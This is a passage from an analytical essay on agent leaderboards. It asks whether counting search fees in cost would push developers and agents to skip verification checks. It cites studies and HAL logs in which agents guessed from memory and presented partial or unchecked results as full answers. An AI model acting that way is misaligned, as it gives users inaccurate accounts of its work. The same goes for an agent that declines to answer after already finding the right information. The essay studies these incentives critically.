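The case against counting tool fees is that they make every verification call look more expensive. A developer who removes these calls saves money on every question but loses accuracy only on those where verification would have corrected an error. If the benchmark has few such questions, the version without verification is cheaper and seems just as accurate, so it replaces the other version on the Pareto frontier.

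One reply is that the board also measures accuracy. If a check corrects the agent's errors on the benchmark, removing it lowers both the score and the cost, so neither version dominates the other and the developer can submit both. This is a good reply as long as the agent makes errors on the benchmark that the check would catch.

Another reply is that a leaderboard that counts only tokens already discourages checking. In the four-turn research run at the start, tokens made up most of the cost of the second search. Adding the fee raises the measured cost of that check by 27%, which strengthens an existing incentive. The reply is weaker for cheap models, where the fee may be several times the token cost. For those models, counting fees could change which version a developer submits.

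Fees also discourage calls that add nothing. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables, and compared versions with and without OTC's efficiency term. The term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, cut response length by about half, and raised accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 points on two sets of claims. Fewer calls therefore don't have to mean worse verification. This may not hold for web search, because these tools read a figure that the model already had, and its contents don't change as facts on the web do.

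These replies fail when the benchmark can't measure the value of a check, either because its answers rarely change or because an agent can often guess them. Suppose a model's memory is out of date on 1% of a benchmark's questions and 10% of a user's, and a search finds the current answer 90% of the time. Searching then adds 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the benchmark and 9 in use. On a benchmark the size of GAIA, 0.9 points is one or two questions, well below the 3.6-point gap that it can resolve. If the agent stopped searching, the leaderboard would show a lower cost and no detectable loss of accuracy. If a search costs 2 cents and an error costs $1, skipping the search would save the user 2 cents per question but add an average of 9 cents in errors.

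BrowseComp may partly meet this condition. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) notes that its clues refer to fixed historical facts, so a model that knows enough can answer without searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro could rarely do so, but the share of such answers will probably grow as models improve. An agent can also suggest an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that successful runs may cost less when they name the answer before retrieving evidence. Once an agent's first guess is usually right on a benchmark, the confirming search is the easiest cost to cut.

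In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents on AssistantBench were more accurate when they guessed from common patterns than when they did the searches the task required. One agent, asked for snowfall over ten years, found only some of the years and presented them as the full result. Another couldn't open a review site and gave a value from memory. A third found the nearest bar and said it had wheelchair access without checking any source.

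The automated review flagged answers like these, which the agent's retrieval didn't fully support, in 67.0% of failed runs and 44.7% of successful ones, excluding runs where the agent declined to answer. Kapoor and colleagues read 49 of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. Some agents missed credit because they followed the benchmark's instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes declined to answer when it had already found the right information.

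The scoring rule was enough to cause this guessing, because it gives no credit for declining to answer. Search fees weren't a cause, since these agents used a browser with no charge per search. On a leaderboard with paid search and the same rule, a successful guess would also save the search fee.

Better questions would address this more directly than leaving fees out of the cost. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a plan to replace, each year, the questions that most leading models can answer without web tools with ones about newer facts. Every question in *LiveBrowseComp* includes at least one clue that depends on a recent fact. Both approaches make memory less useful, but the questions still indicate what to look for. To reward agents that check without being prompted, a board would also need indirect questions like those in *BlindToChange* and a rule that scores "I don't know" above a wrong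 answer.

No published study appears to show that a leaderboard's fee rule has caused developers or agents to skip checks. Evidence is also thin on the opposite incentive, where heavier usage is rewarded. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that judge engineers partly by how many tokens they use. This gives engineers an obvious reason to inflate their usage, but according to the paper, reports that they do so are anecdotal.

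A leaderboard operator could test the effect of counting tool fees by asking developers to tune the same agent for cost and accuracy. Half of the developers, chosen at random, would see only token costs, and the rest would see token costs plus tool fees. The operator would then compare how often the two groups' agents verify their answers and how often they are right about facts that have recently changed.
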